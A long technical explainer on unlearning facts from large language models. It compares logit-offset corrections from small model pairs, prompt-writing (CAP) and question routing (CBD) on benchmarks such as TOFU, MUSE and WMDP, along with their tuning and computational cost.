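The experiments give little guidance on how small a neural pair can be, relative to a very large target, for removing facts. The 1B models had an eighth as many weights as the model they corrected on TOFU, and the 4B models in the merger experiment had about a seventh as many as theirs. At a ratio of one eighth, each small model for a target with a trillion weights would have 125 billion. Relatively smaller models may work less well, since offset unlearning's forget quality fell well below the retrained model's in a test with a small model a fourteenth of the target's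 size.

### Why the models need the same vocabulary

The small models need the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, as the target model, because the offset formula adds the models' lists of scores position by position. If position 5,000 stands for "geology" in the target model and "Tuesday" in the small ones, the formula will lower the score of "geology" because of what the small models learned about "Tuesday". The lists may also have different lengths. Suriyakumar and colleagues list the need for matching tokenizers among the limitations of their method.

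Models that share a name can have different tokenizers. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Llama 3 has about 128,000, so a small Llama 2 model cannot directly correct a large Llama 3 one.

The need for a shared tokenizer makes it harder to find a q that has never learned the unwanted data. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which concerns copyrighted text, describes this problem with Comma 7B, a capable model trained only on openly licensed text. Comma 7B has its own tokenizer, so its scores cannot be combined directly with those of a Llama model. The researchers therefore trained a new model, TinyComma 1.8B, on 169.5 billion tokens of openly licensed text using Llama 3.1's tokenizer. A model like this could also be the starting point for an unlearning pair when the unwanted material is a copyrighted book, as long as the licensed text does not discuss the book in detail.

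### Mapping one vocabulary onto another

Merchant and Levy also tried to use small models from other families by translating between vocabularies:

1. The software turns each token in the small models' vocabulary back into text.
2. It looks for the same text in the target model's vocabulary.
3. If there is no exact match, it removes characters from the end until it finds one.
4. During generation, it applies the small token's logit difference to every compatible token in the target's vocabulary.

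In their example, the small models have a token "abcd" and the target has "abcd", "abcde" and "abcdef". All three of the target's tokens receive the difference calculated for "abcd". The software builds the mapping once, so using it adds almost no computation.

The mapping is imprecise because one token in the small models' vocabulary can correspond to many in the target's. For example, the small models might split "geology" into "geo" and "logy", while the target has single tokens for "geology", "geography" and "geometry". When the small pair lowers the score of "geo" to suppress an author's genre, the mapping lowers the scores of all three words.

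The target's tokens can also end partway through what would normally be a single token for the small models, which then have to continue from text split in a way they rarely saw in training. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) tested a 1B model on English text cut at random points, often in the middle of a word. The model predicted the next character correctly only 29 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent when using a method that considers all the valid ways to split the text. Random cuts are harsher than the boundaries between another model's tokens, so the loss in cross-family unlearning is probably smaller.

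The TOFU results with models from other families were much worse than with Llama models:

| Small models | Form and best setting | Aggregate | Memorization (reversed) | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (same family) | Linear, α = 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (same family) | Rank, k = 20 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Linear, α = 3.0 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
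| OLMo 2 1B | Rank, k = 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Linear, α = 2.4 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Rank, k = 1 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Linear, α = 2.9 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Rank, k = 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

On TOFU, the best cross-family aggregate is 0.59, compared with 0.78 for the same-family linear form. That gap is too large to call the results close, as Merchant and Levy do. They also describe the cross-family results as competitive with other unlearning methods. The best one equals SimNPO's score but is lower than those of NPO (0.67) and gradient difference (0.64), which need no small models. The target also lost between a fifth and three-fifths of its utility, although preserving utility is one of the main reasons to use a pair of small models.

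Their description may be accurate for MUSE, where they plot the cross-family results but give no table of values. MUSE tests models that have not been trained to follow instructions, using short questions with a few worked examples. TOFU tests chat models, which use special markers around each question and tend to phrase answers in particular ways. Small models from another family may therefore differ from the target in format as well as vocabulary, which would do more harm on TOFU.

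Vocabulary may not be the only cause of the drop. The same-family models came from the same project as the target and the retrained model, but the cross-family models needed their own fine-tuning. Testing a Llama pair with the same fine-tuning would help separate the effect of the mapping from that of training.

A more exact approach is to have all the models predict text in shared units. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* converts each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, which in English is usually one character. The researchers used this method to apply the instruction training of an OLMo 2 1B model to Llama 3.1 8B. On arithmetic word problems, the corrected Llama scored 76.6, compared with 55.3 for the original Llama and 51.9 for the small tuned model. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, it scored 59.5, compared with 27.8 for the original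 and 35.2 for the small model. On open-ended instructions, it only matched the small model, at 33.5.

Working byte by byte is slow because an English token averages about 4.5 characters. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) instead converts the models to their largest common vocabulary, so each step can still produce several bytes. Both techniques could replace the prefix mapping in unlearning, but the experiments combined models for other purposes.

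### How results change with α

Merchant and Levy tested the linear form on TOFU at many values of α. In this selection, all columns except the last are for the 1B pair:

| α | Aggregate | Memorization (reversed) | Privacy | Utility | Aggregate with 3B pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 1.2 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
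| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 2.0 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 3.0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 4.0 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Retrained model | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

At α = 0.5, the target retains most of its information about the authors, and its privacy score stays at 0.38. Utility hardly changes up to α = 2, then falls to 0.82 at α = 4. The correction therefore becomes too strong well before it damages other knowledge, so an operator who monitors only utility will notice the problem late.

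The best α fell from 1.5 with the 1B pair to 1.2 with the 3B pair. Proposition 1 may explain this. It sets α to 1/m, where m is the size of the small pair's change as a fraction of the change that retraining would make in the large model. If so, m was about 0.67 for the 1B pair and 0.83 for the 3B pair, so the 3B pair's change was closer in size to the change from retraining.

The best α on MUSE's questions moved the other way, from 0.8 with the 1.3B pair to 1.0 with the 2.7B pair. This still fits the interpretation, since an α below 1 corresponds to an m above 1, meaning that the small pair changed more than retraining would have changed the target. That may have happened because p trained on MUSE's forget set alone for ten passes. On both benchmarks, the larger pair's best α was closer to 1, the exact value for a pair identical to P and Q. But this pattern comes from only two comparisons,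 and the two MUSE pairs also had slightly different learning rates.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tried only four correction strengths, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, with 7B models correcting a 13B target. On TOFU, the best was 0.5 or 1.0, depending on how many authors the model had to forget, and lower values removed too little. On MUSE, 1.0 was best, but it was also the highest value they tried, so the optimum may be higher.

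The best α also depends on what the operator measures. For Merchant and Levy's linear form on MUSE, it was 0.8 for questions and 0.9 for memorized passages, but about 1.5 for privacy. An outsider may therefore still find signs that the articles were in the training data when α is set to best match the retrained model's answers. If the assumption behind Proposition 1 held exactly, one α could satisfy all these tests, so the different best values are further evidence that it holds only roughly.

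A value of α is meaningful only for the pair of small models that produced the offset, so an operator who replaces the pair has to search for α again. The best α was 10 for trigram models on MUSE's questions, and between 2.4 and 3.0 for small models from other families on TOFU.

### When the correction is much too strong

Huang and colleagues show how a single answer changes when α increases. They trained their small model with gradient ascent at α = 1, then changed α while the combined system was in use. The question asks for Hina Ameen's main genre. These are the answers or their opening words:

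| α | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | "Hina Ameen primarily contributes to the geology genre." |
| 0.5 | "Hina Ameen primarily contributes to the genre of geology." |
| 1.0 | "Hina Ameen works primarily in the genre of mythology." |
| 2.0 | "As the book primarily consist narrations revolved historical Daker period" |
| 5.0 | "As writers focus deep introsvosity embits poert calurity" |

At a correction strength of 0.2, the system repeats the training sentence, and at 0.5 it still states the fact but in different words. At 1.0 it gives a fluent but wrong answer, which is the intended result. Above 1.0 it stops producing normal English.

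As α rises, performance on the remaining invented authors falls almost as fast as performance on the forget set, while performance on real authors and world facts falls less. At α = 5, ROUGE on the forget set is below 10, compared with 38.9 for the retrained model, but performance on all the other questions is also poor.

The Divergence Decoding pair preserved utility far better at high values of α, keeping 99 percent of the target's utility at α = 2. The training objective is one likely reason. Gradient ascent may already make extreme changes to the small model's logits, and doubling α doubles those changes. Merchant and Levy trained both of their small models to predict ordinary text, so the two models' logits are more likely to be similar for grammar and common words. Offset unlearning's q also suits only the α used in its training.

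### Over-unlearning can hide in a good score

In the TOFU sweep with the 1B pair, the aggregate falls only from 0.78 to 0.76 between α = 1.5 and α = 3, although the corrected model changes a great deal. Its reversed memorization score rises from 0.56 to 0.76, compared with 0.53 for the retrained model, so at α = 3 it shows much less knowledge of the authors than the retrained model does. Its privacy score falls from 0.95 to 0.64, but the rise in the memorization score offsets this loss in the aggregate.

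Privacy falls because the membership attack also detects over-unlearning. Once α is too high, the forget set stands out by its abnormally low probability.

Leaving out the privacy score makes the problem worse. The average of memorization and utility alone keeps rising until α is around 3.3, where it reaches 0.85, while the retrained model scores about 0.70 on the same measure. Choosing α by this average would make the correction more than twice as strong as the one that best reproduces retraining.

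Merchant and Levy report that a broad range of settings gives results statistically indistinguishable from retraining, but the range that does well on TOFU's privacy score is fairly narrow. The score is at least 0.95 at α = 1.4 and 1.5, and falls to 0.86 at 1.3 and 0.73 at 2.0.

The rank form over-unlearned on TOFU at every setting they tested. These are its results with the 1B pair:

| Tokens blocked (k) | Aggregate | Memorization (reversed) | Privacy | Utility |
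|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Retrained model | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

The lowest reversed memorization score is 0.63, well above the retrained model's 0.53, which is why the aggregate at k = 20 exceeds the retrained model's. The memorization score also jumps up and down as k increases, as it does with the 3B pair. This makes k harder to tune than α, because a value between two good settings may not be good.

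The privacy score at k = 1 is misleading because the privacy tests use the milder correction, which sets each blocked token's logit to the kth largest original logit. When k is 1, a blocked token that already had the target model's highest logit keeps that logit, which probably explains why the privacy score of 0.38 is the same as the uncorrected model's.

A good k does not carry over to other tasks either. Merchant and Levy used both forms to make an image generator that builds pictures from visual tokens forget half of ImageNet's dog classes. GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that each picture showed the requested class. The average for the classes to forget was 97 percent before the correction and 20 percent with the linear form at α = 1. The rank form lowered it only to 77 percent when blocking 20 tokens, the best setting on TOFU, and had to block 250 to reach 20 percent. Raising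 α to 5 in the linear form lowered the average to 1 percent, but the pictures got worse. An AI judge preferred them to the original model's pictures 31 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent at α = 1.

Over-unlearning is sometimes acceptable. Merchant and Levy point out that an operator who wants to prevent toxic output may reasonably suppress it below the level that retraining would give. In other uses, an overly strong correction makes the results wrong.

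### Why backtesting needs the right strength

A backtest checks an investment strategy by running it on past data. Using a language model for this creates look-ahead bias, because the model's training data may cover what happened next. For example, a model asked in a simulated 2007 whether banks are a good investment has been trained on data that includes the 2008 financial crisis. A strategy that avoids banks will do very well in the test, even though it can't predict the next crisis.

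Training a new model only on text from before 2008 would remove the bias, but Merchant and Levy consider this impractical for a state-of-the-art model. It would be very expensive, and there may not be enough older text, since much of what such models train on is recent.

The corrected model needs the right degree of uncertainty. Merchant and Levy give the example of a recession that people at the time thought had a 20 percent chance of happening. Suppose the original model, trained on data that includes the outcome, assigns it a probability of 95 percent. If α is too low, the corrected model might still assign 60 percent, and the backtest will overstate how well the strategy anticipates trouble. If α is too high, it might assign 2 percent. The strategy then takes risks that an investor at the time would have avoided, and a bank using the model for a stress test misjudges its losses. The rank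 form is especially unsuitable here because it can give a token zero probability when the correct probability is 20 percent.

Another financial test targeted old information rather than new. A language model's output can still favour a company long after its fortunes have changed. Merchant and Levy tested this with Southwest and United, two American airlines whose reputations had reversed. They trained p on reports about both airlines' performance from 2014 to 2016 and q on reports from 2022 to 2024. They then had Gemma 3 27B choose two stocks in each of several industries. The correction changed its airline picks and reduced the bias towards the older view. However, there is no correct portfolio to compare with, so the experiment shows that the offset moved the choices in the intended direction, but not whether it moved them by the right amount.

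### Choosing α without a retrained model

An operator who does not have Q can still estimate what Q would do by using a smaller model and by testing the target on material it was not trained on. None of these studies tested the following steps as a complete procedure, but their results suggest why each step is needed.

1. **Rehearse on a model that is cheap to retrain.** Choose a medium-sized model from the target's family and some invented or private records similar to the forget set. Fine-tune one copy with the records and one without them, which gives a small-scale P and Q. Train a small pair in the planned way and find the α that brings the corrected model closest to the retrained one. Because the best α changes with the size of the pair, repeat this with another size ratio and note the trend.

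2. **Collect comparison material that the target has never seen.** For customer records, this could be records created after the target's training ended. For questions about people, it could be questions about newly invented people. The target's scores on this material indicate how well it can guess without having learned the answers, which is roughly how Q should perform on the forget set. The estimate is too low if Q could learn something about the forget set's subjects from documents that remain in the training data.

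3. **Sweep α in small steps.** The best values for neural pairs with the target's vocabulary mostly fell between 0.8 and 1.5, so steps of 0.1 in that range are sensible, with a few higher values to reveal over-unlearning. A pair from another family needs a wider search. The test should use the same method of picking tokens as the finished service, because an answer that never appears when the software always takes the top token may appear when it samples.

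4. **Match the comparison material.** Increase α until the target scores about as well on the forget set as on the unseen material, then stop. A membership attack that compares the two should have an AUC near 0.5. If the AUC moves towards 0.5 and then away from it on the other side, α has passed the right value. The two sets need to be similar in date and subject, or the attack may separate them for reasons unrelated to training.

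5. **Check each kind of question separately.** Test reworded questions that played no part in choosing α, as well as questions about similar people or events that the model should still know. If they need different values of α, the operator has to decide which error is worse. Someone suppressing dangerous instructions would choose the higher value, while someone running a backtest would want the errors in both directions to be small.

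For a backtest, published forecasts and market prices from the period provide another check on α. If forecasters in 2007 put the chance of a recession at 20 percent and the corrected model puts it at 2 percent, α is probably too high. A single event is weak evidence, since a good model could disagree with the forecasters. But if the corrected model assigns a lower probability than they did to nearly every event that later happened, the correction is too strong.

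## Guiding a large model that returns only text

Most customers of a commercial model cannot correct its logits, because they send it text and get only text back. This leaves outside developers few ways to make the model withhold knowledge.

### What commercial interfaces return

A logit correction may need to change the score of any token, but in late 2026 the main commercial interfaces let users adjust the scores of only a fraction of tokens, or none.

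According to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*, models return log-probabilities only when their reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable public model, and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that setting, so they never return log-probabilities. Other models in the family, such as GPT-6.1 Terra, have it. Anthropic's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests to see log-probabilities or alter logits, according to *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. In contrast, Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how its Vertex AI service can return log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each step. But a developer's forum post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that a newer Google interface seems to lack the option.

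The top 20 scores might be enough to correct the answer to a multiple-choice question, but not to guide free text, where the offset may need to raise the score of a plausible alternative outside that set.

OpenAI's "logit bias" setting adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling, according to its interface reference. The service does the addition, so a customer could in principle apply an offset without seeing any scores. Divergence Decoding's rank form would only need a value of −100 for each blocked token. But the bias stays fixed for a whole reply, while the offset changes at every token, so the software would have to request the answer one token at a time. The small models would also have to share the vocabulary of OpenAI's model.

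Text-only access therefore rules out offset unlearning, ULD, UCD and Divergence Decoding, as well as every other method that needs the target model's weights or internal state. A developer can still change the model's input text or decide which questions reach it.

### Training a small model to write prompts

In *CAP* (Controllable Alignment Prompting), Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a short text that goes before the user's question. In the main tests, the small model was Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion weights), and it learned by working with Llama 2 7B.

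Ordinary training would need a gradient from the large model's answer back to the small model's weights, and a gradient cannot pass through a choice of words. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning, in which the small model tries out prompts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely:

1. The software draws a question and its correct answer from the forget set or the retain set.
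2. The small model writes three "forgetting" prompts, which should stop the large model from answering correctly, and three "retaining" prompts, which should help it.
3. The software puts each prompt before the question and sends the result to the large model, whose weights never change.
4. It scores the large model's answers.
5. It updates the small model with a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move a model.

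The variant keeps four earlier versions of the small model and penalizes distance from the nearest one, which allows more exploration than staying close to a single version.

The reward is a weighted sum of three scores:

reward = λ₁ · information + λ₂ · correctness + λ₃ · length

In theory, the information score is based on mutual information, which measures how much one text reveals about another. A forgetting prompt should lead to an answer that reveals little about the correct one, and a retaining prompt to an answer that reveals a lot. Mutual information is too hard to compute here, so the researchers turn each text into a vector and measure distances. For a forgetting prompt, the score is

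distance(answer, correct answer) − distance(answer, question)

which is high when the answer stays on the subject of the question but far from the truth. For a retaining prompt, the score is high when the answer is more similar to its own correct answer than to those of other questions in the batch.

A forgetting prompt gets a higher correctness score when the large model answers incorrectly, and a retaining prompt gets a higher score when the model answers correctly. The length score is highest at a chosen prompt length and falls as the prompt gets shorter or longer.

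### CAP's results

Wang and colleagues tested CAP on knowledge that models had learned in their original training. RWKU has questions about 200 famous people, and its score here is a weighted average of four measures of similarity between the model's answer and the reference. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, with four options each, so guessing gets about 25 percent right. The table gives some of Wang and colleagues' published results. In-context unlearning is an earlier method that puts examples with deliberately wrong labels into the prompt.

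| Model | Method | RWKU similarity | Biology | Chemistry | Security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 63.0 | 63.7 | 44.3 | 45.8 | 54.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAP | 6.2 | 24.8 | 24.5 | 26.6 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 66.4 | 74.6 | 57.8 | 60.5 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | CAP | 9.4 | 32.5 | 22.3 | 28.9 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 87.6 | 88.8 | 74.0 | 66.5 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | In-context unlearning | 36.7 | 38.6 | 49.2 | 24.6 | 81.5 |
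| GPT-4.1 | CAP | 7.5 | 35.9 | 37.8 | 29.1 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 86.5 | 83.6 | 69.9 | 67.5 | 84.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | In-context unlearning | 41.8 | 33.2 | 31.5 | 23.3 | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | CAP | 8.4 | 30.3 | 34.5 | 32.6 | 82.4 |

CAP removed most of the correct answers and lowered MMLU exam scores by 2 to 4 points. Its clearest advantage over in-context unlearning is on questions about people. The two methods are closer on hazardous knowledge, and in-context unlearning gave lower accuracy on the security questions with both of the largest models. With CAP, GPT-4.1 still scored well above chance on biology and chemistry.

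These tests don't include a retrained model, so they cannot show how close CAP comes to Q. Its sample answers suggest that it often differs from Q. For example, when asked what year the actor Jeff Goldblum made his film debut, the model with CAP declines to help. A model that had never read about him would more likely guess or say it didn't know.

On multiple-choice questions, the published prompts work by misinforming the large model. One WMDP question is about how the anthrax spores were mainly spread in the 2001 US attacks, and the correct answer is by post. CAP's prompts include the false claims that official records confirm airborne release in public places and that the postal explanation came from early media speculation. The large model then chooses airborne release. A wrong answer may be acceptable for a service meant to withhold dangerous instructions, but if the question is about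 a person, it could replace private facts with false ones.

The examples also raise a doubt about how CAP would work in practice. The small model's template includes both the question and the correct answer, and several of the sample prompts name the correct option in order to deny it. Real users would ask questions without supplying the answers, and the paper's deployment procedure does not explain where the answers would come from. The procedure also gives no rule for deciding when an ordinary question should get a retaining prompt. During deployment, the large model receives three candidate prompts and an instruction to choose or adjust the one that best allows it to refuse. If the tests supplied correct answers for the forget set, their results overstate what CAP would achieve on new questions.

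Wang and colleagues limited prompts to 16 tokens after finding that WMDP biology accuracy was 29.8 with 8 tokens, 24.8 with 16 and 26.1 with 32. But the sample prompts are far longer than 16 tokens, which is also puzzling.

### Changing the models in CAP

A text prompt does not depend on a shared vocabulary, so the small and large models can come from different families. Wang and colleagues replaced Qwen3-0.6B with Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma 3 1B and report that each could guide the large model. All three are about the same size, so the comparison tests the choice of family more than size.

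They also kept Qwen3-0.6B and changed the large model it trained with. They then tested every version on the same new target, Llama 3 8B:

| Large model used in training | WMDP accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 32.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.3 | 57.5 |
| Llama 2, larger version | 25.1 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.1 | 55.9 |

Training the prompt writer against a 3B model was almost as effective as training it against DeepSeek-V3, which has several hundred billion weights. A developer could therefore train it against a cheap open model and then use it with an expensive commercial one, as the researchers did with GPT-4.1. Unlike the offset formula, CAP doesn't need a small model that changes in the same way as the large one would under retraining. The small model only has to find wording that misleads or restrains language models in general.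 A newer model that is better at rejecting false claims might be harder to control this way.

The target's weights never change, so removing the prompt restores all of its knowledge. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage because an operator can reverse a mistaken removal immediately. They did not test reversal, but it follows from the design.

### Sending questions to a different model

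Controlled Behavioral Divergence, the method in *CBD*, leaves the user's question unchanged and selects which model should answer it. Like the logit methods, it pairs a reference model (q) that has not trained on the forget set with a probe model (p) that has. Both start from TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion weights. The probe learns to predict the answers in the forget set, while a penalty keeps its output close to the reference model's on the retain set.

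For each incoming question, the software compares the two models' probabilities for the next token at a series of positions. At position t, the difference is

dₜ = ½ · [KL(q, p) + KL(p, q)]

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Adding both directions makes the result the same whichever model comes first. The relevance score s is the average of dₜ over the chosen positions. For open questions, these lie along an answer that both small models score. For multiple-choice questions, they lie near the point where the chosen option should appear. If s is above a threshold τ, the reference model answers. Otherwise the question goes to the target.

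The researchers set τ by scoring sample questions from the forget and retain sets, trying a list of candidate thresholds and keeping the one that best separates the two groups. This step needs examples from both sets but no access to the target model.

The main difficulty is that questions to block and questions to allow can have almost the same wording. In TOFU, the forget set includes a question about whether any of Adib Jarrah's works became films or series, and the retain set includes the same question about Femi Oluwatoyin. A probe trained on the Jarrah question can differ from the reference model on any question with that wording.

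The researchers therefore restrict how the probe's weights can change. For a direction v in the space of weights, they compute

(vᵀ F_f v) / (vᵀ (F_r + μI) v)

F_f and F_r are Fisher matrices, estimated from the gradients on the forget set and the retain set. The numerator approximates how much a small step along v changes the model's output on the forget set. The denominator does the same for the retain set, with a small term μI (a constant times the identity matrix) added for numerical stability. The software finds the directions with the highest ratios and keeps only the part of each forget-set update that lies in their span.

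This step is essential when the forget set is large. A simpler version only avoids directions that matter to the retain set. With two authors to forget, its scores separated the two kinds of question with an AUC of 0.956, compared with 0.993 for the full method. With 20 authors, its AUC fell to 0.478, no better than guessing, while the full method reached 0.960.

### How often the router is wrong

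In a test of forgetting 20 of TOFU's authors, CBD caught 93 percent of questions about them and wrongly diverted 3 percent of questions about other authors. ROUGE on the forget set was 38.2, close to the retrained model's 39.9. Model utility was 74.9, compared with 75.4 for the original target model.

The system's average ROUGE score matches the retrained model's, but the risks for the people in the data can be very different. At a miss rate of 7 percent, about 28 of the 400 questions in the forget set reach the unchanged target, which usually recites the answer. The other 372 go to a small model that guesses, whereas the retrained model has to guess on all 400.

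False alarms occurred mostly on questions similar to the forget set. All three scores on general facts were identical to the target's, which suggests that the router did not divert those questions. But most questions to a service that handles thousands of similar customer records would resemble the forget set. If the service received 10,000 questions about customers, and 10 concerned someone whose records it must withhold, then at CBD's rates it would divert about 9 of those 10 and about 300 legitimate questions.

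CBD cut Zephyr 7B's accuracy on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, from 51.0 to 25.7 percent, about the level of guessing. CBD was trained on 600 samples from the three hazardous fields and tested on all 3,668 questions, so its router must have recognized many questions it had not trained on. In the same test, ULD and offset unlearning lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, although ULD may again have lacked the rewritten training data it depends on.

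The side effects were larger here than on TOFU, as accuracy on MMLU fell from 59.0 to 52.7 percent. If TinyLlama only guesses on this exam, this drop means the router diverted almost one in five questions. MMLU includes questions on biology, chemistry and computer science, which probably resemble the hazardous ones. A stricter threshold would divert fewer MMLU questions but let more hazardous ones through.

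Training the probe and selecting the directions took about three minutes and fit on one graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Afterwards, both small models must process every question before the target can start answering.

### Compared with correcting the logits

| | Logit correction | CAP | CBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed from the target | Logits at every token, and usually the same vocabulary | Text replies, from the target or a substitute | Nothing |
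| What the operator stores | One or two small models, one of which has usually learned the forget set | The prompt writer and possibly the correct answers | Two small models, one trained on the forget set, and a threshold |
| Failure on the forget set | The unwanted answer becomes less likely but can still appear | The target ignores the prompt | The target answers in full |
| Failure on other questions | Probabilities shift | The target refuses or repeats a false claim | A much weaker model answers |

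Because CBD does not depend on the target model, its router works as before when a provider replaces that model without notice. A logit correction may then need a new pair of small models and a new search for α.

CBD's errors are harder to limit than those of a logit correction, which still reduces the chance of every unwanted answer it affects even when it is slightly too weak. CBD's protection is all or nothing for each question, and a persistent user can rephrase the question. If each attempt had an independent 7 percent chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, but a user who finds a wording that works can reuse it.

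CBD can also miss information that the user does not ask for directly. If the user asks for novelists from a certain city, the target might name an author in the forget set, even though the question did not make the small models disagree. A logit correction acts on every token of the answer, so it could still lower the probability of the author's name. The earlier passport question is hard for both methods because p and q may agree on it.

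CBD's probe has the same privacy drawback as ULD's assistant, because it has learned the answers in the forget set.

### Whether withholding an answer is unlearning

Wang and colleagues argue that when only the provider can access a model's weights, unlearning has to concern the model's outputs. Ren and colleagues' definition partly supports this, because it measures only the distance between a method's output distribution and the retrained model's. By that definition, a filter would have unlearned the data if its replies were indistinguishable from the retrained model's, however it produced them.

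CAP does not meet this standard when it refuses a question or repeats a planted falsehood, because Q would do neither. CBD comes closer, since a model not trained on the forget set answers the diverted questions. But that model, TinyLlama, is far weaker than Q would be, and its original training may have included the unwanted material.

Wang and colleagues also claim that CAP achieves "deep unlearning". They recorded Llama 2 7B's internal activity on sensitive questions and found that CAP's prompts reduced the strong activations. This shows that the prompts change how the model processes the questions, as many other changes to the input would. The strong activations return when the prompts are taken away, so the measurement is not evidence that the knowledge has been removed.

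As with logit corrections, the objection to calling this unlearning is that the target still has the knowledge. The CBD paper largely accepts this. It describes the method as reducing the exposure of the data, not erasing it from the target, and assumes that every question passes through the router. It also cites work finding that in-context unlearning may conceal knowledge without removing it.

That assumption matters most for outside developers. A company that builds a chatbot on a commercial model can filter its own chatbot, but the provider's other customers still reach the unfiltered model. If a person asks for her records to be erased, the company's filter leaves the copy in the provider's model untouched. Wang and colleagues value being able to reverse the filter easily, but this is also a drawback for her, because anyone who controls the service can restore the answers by switching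 the filter off.

A company that only needs its own chatbot to stop answering certain questions can judge CAP or CBD by how many unwanted answers the chatbot still gives and how many legitimate ones it stops giving. Calling the result "unlearning" is misleading if it leads a customer or a regulator to believe that the data is gone.

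## Running the correction live or training it into the large model

An operator who controls the target model can run a pair of small models live to correct every token the target generates, or use the pair once to produce corrected probabilities as training labels for the target. Live correction adds computation to every answer but leaves the target's weights unchanged. Training takes more computation at the start and changes the weights, but the target then runs without the pair. Merchant and Levy tried both methods with Divergence Decoding.

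### The extra computation

A model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it processes, a multiplication and an addition. A target with N weights therefore needs about 2N operations per token, and two small models with n weights each need another 2n apiece:

cost with correction / cost without = (2N + 2n + 2n) / 2N = 1 + 2n/N

Running two small models of n parameters each beside a target of N parameters adds a share of 2n/N, so two 1B models add 20 percent to a 10B target. By the same formula, the 1B pair used on TOFU adds 25 percent to its 8B target, and UCD's 13B pair adds 37 percent to a 70B target. ULD runs only one small model, so it adds n/N.

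Merchant and Levy checked the estimate by timing more than 1,200 combinations of models on servers with eight graphics processors (GPUs). They divided the total GPU time of all three models by the target's time alone, and the results closely matched the formula. The small models also take up memory, about 4 gigabytes for a 1B pair and about 52 for a 13B pair at two bytes per weight.

### The extra waiting time

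In most of the configurations that Merchant and Levy timed, the correction made a reply take less than 0.1 percent longer. The delay can be this small even with 20 percent more computation because the small models ran on their own GPUs at the same time as the target. One pair of small models served several copies of the target. The added delay came mainly from sending logits between GPUs before each token.

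That delay grows with the vocabulary because there are more scores to send. It matters less for a large target, which spends longer on each token. With the largest vocabulary tested, about 262,000 tokens, replies from targets below 20 billion weights took 0.2 to 0.5 percent longer.

Without extra hardware, the delay is much greater. Liu and colleagues ran the three models of their fine-tuning method one after another on the same GPUs. Using two 7B models to guide a 13B model took about 2.4 times as long as generating text with a directly tuned 13B model. For a 70B model, it took about 1.5 times as long. A trial version that ran the models in parallel was about as fast as a single tuned model, but it used three GPUs instead of one.

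Software also has a large effect on speed. *ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025) used the offset formula to transfer reasoning from small to large models that read both images and text. Its 32B model and two 7B models shared eight GPUs and finished a set of mathematics problems in 501 seconds. A directly tuned 32B model took 451 seconds on the same hardware. With the simpler software used by earlier researchers, the three-model system took 19,133 seconds.

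| Models | How they ran | Extra computation (2n/N) | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B with two 7B (Liu and colleagues) | In turn, same GPU | 108% | about 140% |
| 70B with two 7B (Liu and colleagues) | In turn, same GPUs | 20% | about 50% |
| 32B with two 7B (Xiao and colleagues) | In parallel, same GPUs | 44% | 11% |
| Many combinations (Merchant and Levy) | In parallel, extra GPUs | up to 100% | mostly below 0.1% |

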